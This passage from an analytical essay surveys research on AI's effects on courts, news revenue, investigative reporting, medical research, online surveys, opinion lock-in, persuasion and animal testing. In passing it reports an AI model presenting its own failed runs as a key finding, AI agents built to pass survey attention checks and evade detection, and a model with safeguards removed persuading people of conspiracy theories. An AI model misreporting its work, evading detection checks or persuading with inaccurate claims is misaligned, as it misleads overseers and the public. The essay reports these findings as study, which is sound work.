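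The same records can be used against the person who wrote them. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with the chatbot Claude, because an AI model is not a lawyer and the defendant could not expect confidentiality. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed. A woman who used a chatbot to work out whether her employer had harassed her may have to let the employer's lawyers read every doubt she expressed. If people come to expect this, some will decide not to sue.

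The evidence suggests that AI helps courts modestly. We can be fairly confident that it helps lawyers find proof in large collections of documents, because they can measure how well it works. We can be less confident that it helps people without a lawyer. Judges have counted the cases AI invented, but nobody has counted how many people with a good claim reached court only because of a chatbot, or how many lost such a claim because of one.

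### What AI answers do to newspapers

News sites get many of their readers from Google, which now often answers questions itself above the list of links. *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (Chartbeat, 2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025 across the sites Chartbeat measures. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the fall from July 2025 to July 2026 at 40 per cent, twice as steep as in the year before.

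AI answers probably explain part of the fall in search traffic to news sites. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of searches without an AI summary and 8 per cent of those with one, and they clicked on a source inside the summary about 1 per cent of the time. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that never needed a click, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026), by a search specialist, notes that fewer people have been going straight to news sites as well, and argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' trouble.

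Small publishers have lost the most visits from search. Over two years, these visits fell by 60 per cent for publishers with fewer than 10,000 page views a day and by 22 per cent for those with more than 100,000, according to Chartbeat data reported by Search Engine Land. Visits from ChatGPT tripled in 2025 but still made up less than 1 per cent of the total. However, more readers came directly or through messaging apps, so total page views fell by only 6 per cent. The drop in search visits therefore overstates how much of their audience publishers have lost.

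*Life after SEO*, a Reuters Institute article published in October 2026, found no settled method for appearing in AI answers, according to Abu-Fadel's summary. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a page to appear high in search results.) Staff at Axios, the Guardian and The Athletic described in the article how they are adapting. Axios tests questions that readers might ask and counts how often its stories appear, but the same question can produce different answers and sources each time. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA thinks small outlets may do well when they have local information that few others can supply.

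That may help a local paper to be cited, but citations don't bring in the money to pay reporters. In Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026), Jason Pramas argues that outlets need search traffic to build an audience, which they then turn into advertising income or donations. Pramas has an interest in the matter, since the nonprofit newsroom he runs in Boston is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

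Investigations are especially vulnerable to such losses because the newspaper pays for them while other people get most of the benefit. The economist James Hamilton studied a series in the Raleigh *News & Observer* on failures in North Carolina's probation system. He estimated that the series cost the paper about $200,000 and that the reforms it prompted were worth tens of millions of dollars to the public in their first year, mainly because they prevented murders. AI answers worsen this imbalance because readers can learn what an investigation found without visiting the newspaper's website.

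Losing a newspaper seems to affect how institutions behave. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter found in 2022 that after a local American paper closed, penalties for misconduct at nearby company sites rose by about 15 per cent. But those closures happened before AI search. The claim that AI answers are already reducing the number of investigations is inferred from lost traffic, not from a count of investigations or of the money spent on them.

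### Investigations that used AI

But AI has also helped reporters find things they would probably have missed. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a nonprofit newsroom, had thousands of police misconduct files whose official categories hid much of what people had complained about. Trina Reynolds-Tyler and her colleagues asked volunteers to label some of the files, then trained a program called Judy to search the rest. It found 54 complaints about how officers had handled missing-person cases. The complaints helped support "Missing in Chicago", a series by Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway about the police's neglect of missing black women and girls. The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

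The *New York Times* won another Pulitzer that year for its coverage of the war in Gaza. For one investigation, it trained a program to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Reporters checked the results by eye and identified more than 200 craters that matched 2,000-pound bombs. Later in 2024, the paper used AI to transcribe and search over 400 hours of recorded meetings of a group preparing to challenge American election results.

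In all three investigations AI did the searching, and reporters could check each result by opening the file, looking at the image or playing the recording. A false lead took them a few minutes to rule out. By contrast, a false complaint to the ombudsman takes almost no effort to send and several days to investigate.

The investigations also began with evidence that someone had already obtained. The Invisible Institute had the police files because a journalist had won a long lawsuit for access to such records. AI could not have read the Kentucky file on Purdue while it was sealed. AI also would not have helped much in Sweden, where historians had already published the facts about sterilisation.

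AI therefore almost certainly makes paid reporters who have documents more effective, but AI answers are also moderately likely to reduce the number of such reporters. The net effect is probably positive for national newspapers, which have lost less search traffic and can build their own tools. It is probably negative for small papers, though confidence in this is low because nobody has yet measured the loss in investigations. The *Winston-Salem Journal*, which pursued the sterilisation files, and the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*, which pursued the opioid shipments, were both local papers at the time.

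## Whether AI strengthens outcome data, turnover of opinion and substitutes

AI can search medical images for researchers as well as police files for reporters. In 2021 Emma Pierson and her colleagues used it to study why black Americans with arthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Doctors grade these X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1950s by studying white British patients. Pierson's team instead trained a program to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient would report. The doctors' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the difference in pain between black patients and others, while the program's scores accounted for 43 per cent. Much of the extra pain therefore had a physical cause that the usual scale missed.

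Few people could find such a pattern by eye in thousands of X-rays. But the researchers, not the program, decided to trust what patients said about their pain. A program trained on the doctors' grades would have repeated the doctors' mistake.

### Choosing what to study

AI models are better at carrying out a study than at deciding what to study or what its results mean. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of its runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about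 the models it was studying.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. But the best average had risen to 82 per cent, so this weakness may not last.

A test by Free Systems, summarised by Yang (2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews, supports the same conclusion. It compared AI models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. Judges who did not know whose work they were assessing preferred GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs to Snyder's 93 per cent of the time. When they judged which questions were worth studying, every OpenAI model won less than half of its comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder.

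The history of infant surgery suggests that this matters. Kanwaljeet Anand's trial had a simple design that a current model could probably produce in seconds if asked, but for decades before the trial nobody had asked for one.

AI models may also overlook the possibility that a supposed difference does not exist. Findings of this kind have often exposed errors. Evelyn Hooker's judges could not tell gay men from straight men, lobotomy gave patients in Ontario no clear advantage after five years, and opioids worked no better than other painkillers for chronic pain. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a hypothesis of no effect unless told to, though people do so more freely. In 39 million papers published between 2010 and 2025, claims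 of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible, and a researcher can easily ask a model for such a hypothesis. But a researcher who just accepts the model's suggestions is less likely to test whether a popular treatment does nothing.

### Surveys that AI can answer

Many harms never enter an official record, so researchers have to ask people about them, increasingly through online surveys, where an AI model can pose as a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to take surveys by itself. The program begins each survey with an invented person's age, race, education, income and home state. It stores its earlier answers and types one key at a time, with occasional mistakes.

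The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often this happens, using a survey that contained 12 detection tests. AI agents took the survey, as did 211 people in person and respondents from seven online platforms. Five of the tests separated people from AI agents well. At least one of these five was failed by 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person, 6 per cent of respondents on the platform Prolific and 41 per cent on a service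 that used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

The survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. AI responses on Mechanical Turk had probably made this use of AI look more acceptable to the public than it was.

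One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection every time, although the designer did not try to beat one of the five best tests. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way, but a company that wanted its patients to look satisfied would not need to. It could generate 500 fake patient responses for about $3,100, and it would know the tests in advance if it had commissioned the survey.

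Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and treats several separate risks as one. The journal that published Westwood rejected their letter. Of its five authors, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang's low figure for Prolific gives their view some independent support. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers another reassuring study, also partly by Prolific staff, which an outside researcher called rigorous.

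Real people who get help from AI may be a more common problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a researcher studying how patients describe their pain cannot tell whether the words are the patients' own.

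### Who controls the records

Whoever holds the records still decides who can analyse them. Pierson's team could use the X-rays because a publicly funded study shares them with researchers. Hospitals, insurers and employers rarely share their records this way, and their own analysts can use AI to find a damaging pattern without telling anyone. A government can also stop collecting data. In September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture cancelled its annual survey of how many households struggle to afford food, which had run for about thirty years.

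AI probably strengthens outcome data overall. We can be fairly confident of this in medicine, where good records often exist and researchers can check a pattern on new patients. Confidence should be low for wrongs that researchers can study only through surveys, because AI makes survey answers easier to fake as well as to analyse.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI models could make it harder for a society to change its mind. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who write about a practice approve of it. A developer trains a model on their writing and their ratings of its answers, so the model learns to describe the practice favourably. Users take its answer for the view of a neutral third party, though it partly reflects their own opinions. Those who already approve become surer, and some doubters change their minds. The developer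 then trains the next version on what these users write and prefer. Perhaps 65 in 100 now approve, so the new version describes the practice more favourably and persuades a few more people, even though no one has learned anything new about it.

The mathematical version has one model and *N* − 1 users. Each user keeps gathering evidence, tells the model what they believe, and hears back a summary of what everyone believes. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means full trust. The group locks in if:

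(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each round trip from the model to the users and back multiplies confidence by the left-hand side. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, this factor is 4, so the recycled confidence soon outweighs the users' own evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and the users converge on the truth.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so even a billion users would not guarantee lock-in. Their theorem shows that a locked-in group will not settle on exactly the right value, but a belief that is "false" in this sense could still be very close to right. In the model, users' errors are random and tend to cancel out. The people who accepted slavery or eugenics mostly erred in the same direction, so feeding their opinions back to them could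 have locked in a much larger error.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents. Each agent started with an opinion from a Reddit forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round the agents consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the same model summarising what they had told it. Over 200 rounds the agents' opinions converged, usually near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work among AI agents that are told to trust an authority and receive no outside evidence. Unlike these agents, people argue with each other, read the news and sometimes notice that a chatbot is repeating their own views.

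Qiu and colleagues studied real users, analysing a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a public website. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were, and looked for sudden bends in the trend when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that date suggests the switch caused it. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test. But over the whole period it fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with the older GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, six measures all suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

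Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Perhaps people use a better model for different tasks. What people typed to the chatbot may also differ from what they believe. A loop would require the new versions to have learned their ideas from users whom earlier versions had influenced, and nobody has shown that this happened.

People pick up some habits from AI models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in human speech within two years of its release. But adopting a word is a much smaller change than adopting a moral belief.

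AI companies could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model and following their opinions over time. They also hold the conversation records that outside researchers would need.

### Training models on moral change

Developers could instead try to build models that keep up with moral change. *ProgressGym* (2024), an earlier project also led by Tianyi Alex Qiu, supplied 18 language models trained on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. Its three kinds of task test whether a training method can follow values as they change, predict how they will change next, or cope with the model's influence on the people it learns from. The project also included some simple methods for other researchers to build on.

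The tasks address a weakness of ordinary training, which treats human values as fixed. But predicting where opinion will go does not show whether it is right. A method that extended the trend in educated opinion from 1900 to 1925 would probably have recommended more sterilisation. Historical texts also come mostly from people who had the education and freedom to write, so a model trained on them would learn from much more writing by slaveholders than by the people they enslaved.

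It is also hard to tell when somebody's values have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in such things as how many children they had, how much they drank and how long they had waited. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, saw six of the pairs repeatedly. On average they changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some had begun to use a simpler rule, and others seemed to answer partly at random. Models trained on the answers were less accurate for people who changed their answers often, and for some of these people became less accurate over time.

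People who are asked the same moral question twice may change their answer because their view has changed, or only because they are tired. A developer who averages out every change as noise will miss the first signs of moral change, but treating every change as real would train the model on answers that only reflect tiredness. Asking a third time would help, as it does in opinion surveys, because a lasting change should show up again. Even a lasting change may be a mistake, and to judge that, the developer would need to know what prompted it, such as a patient's account or a new fact about survival rates.

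### Replacing models and persuading people

Developers replace their models within months, which seems to make lock-in less likely. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44 per cent had expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34 per cent had weakened. Most of the expired findings were about failures of ability, such as inventing references. The 11 that persisted or grew stronger were mostly about preferences and judgement. For example, models that grade answers now favour their own work more strongly.

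Replacing a model therefore seems to correct mistakes caused by limited ability more reliably than those caused by biased judgement. A new model, like a new cohort of people, has no evidence of its own and can inherit its predecessors' errors. But cohort replacement depends on older people dying, whereas a developer who recognises an error can correct it for hundreds of millions of users at once.

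AI can also change the minds of living people, contrary to the view that minds do not change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI models were more persuasive even when these experts chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with a model that had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

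Chatbots may be less persuasive when they have to hide their attempts to persuade. If so, lock-in is less likely, because a model that only repeats common opinions should have even less influence than one designed to persuade. Lock-in could still happen, because the feared loop would run for years and affect many opinions at once.

### Whether persuasion tracks truth

Changes of mind, like the turnover of generations, are evidence about a practice only if they lead to correct views more often than mistaken ones. In one encouraging study from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A fact-checker found almost all of the chatbot's claims accurate, and the conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies.

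But the researchers had asked the chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories. In a later study, Costello and others removed a model's safeguards and told it to argue for such theories. This raised belief in the theories about as effectively as arguing against them had lowered it. The model became much worse at promoting them when it was told to use only accurate information. True claims therefore have an advantage, but only if somebody requires the model to be accurate.

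Commercial and political users may have little reason to do that. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and his colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Few people can check twenty claims during a conversation, so a false one may persuade them as much as a true one.

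Even an accurate chatbot could mislead people. In 1949, a chatbot defending lobotomy could have truthfully cited a Nobel Prize and thousands of patients whose doctors said they had improved, but nobody had yet run a proper comparison to show whether the operation helped.

We can be fairly confident that AI has made it easier to change people's minds, at least over the period the experiments cover. This probably doesn't make changes of opinion a better guide to moral error, because the same tools work for either side. Lock-in is a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is weak, so we should have low confidence in any estimate of its likelihood.

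### AI and animal testing

In a 2018 Pew survey, 52 per cent of Americans already opposed using animals in scientific research. If people keep experimenting on animals mainly because they see no alternative, as Pleasants argues about slavery, a good computer model could do more for laboratory animals than another campaign.

American law stopped specifically requiring animal tests for new drugs in 2022, but regulators and companies mostly kept using them. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal tests the exception in drug-safety research within three to five years. The agency proposed relying more on AI models that predict whether a drug is toxic, on human cells grown in the laboratory, and on "organ chips", small devices in which living cells imitate an organ.

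The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, drugs made from proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. Animal tests can be poor predictors of how these drugs affect people. In 2006 six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times larger.

In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip six-month monkey studies for many antibodies. The agency says that testing one such drug typically uses more than 100 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each. The change would save a substantial amount, but it owes little to AI. The FDA bases it largely on experience with earlier antibodies, for which longer studies seldom revealed a danger that shorter ones had missed. The FDA also approved its first AI tool for drug development that month, but the tool helps doctors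 read liver biopsies from human patients and does not replace an animal test.

Britain published its own strategy in November 2025. It aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to reduce some drug studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030.

AI has a stronger record with industrial chemicals. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and his colleagues trained a program on the results of past animal tests of about 10,000 chemicals. Across nine common safety tests, its predictions matched the animal results 87 per cent of the time, whereas repeating an animal test gave the same result only about 81 per cent of the time. For those tests, the program may well replace further animal testing. But it was trained to predict effects on animals, so if rabbits react to a chemical that is harmless to people, even a perfect version would still label it hazardous. To predict harm to people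 better than animal tests do, developers need data from human cells or patients, which are harder to get.

Animals are also still hard to replace when a drug affects several organs at once, might harm a fetus, or does damage only after months. Companies usually test an ordinary pill on two species, one of them a rodent, before long trials in people. Even under the draft guidance on antibodies, they would generally run animal studies of up to three months. Scientists also do much of their animal research to learn how bodies and diseases work, not to meet safety rules, and a model cannot learn biology that nobody has discovered. AI could increase the number of animal tests for a while if it helps companies invent new drugs faster than regulators accept other ways to test them.

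AI therefore probably strengthens substitutes, though so far only modestly. Moderate confidence in this is reasonable for routine chemical tests, where researchers have measured how well the programs work, but confidence should be low for whole-body effects and basic research. If animal testing does decline this way, it may end as quietly as lobotomy did, because the FDA argues mainly that the alternatives are more accurate, faster and less expensive.
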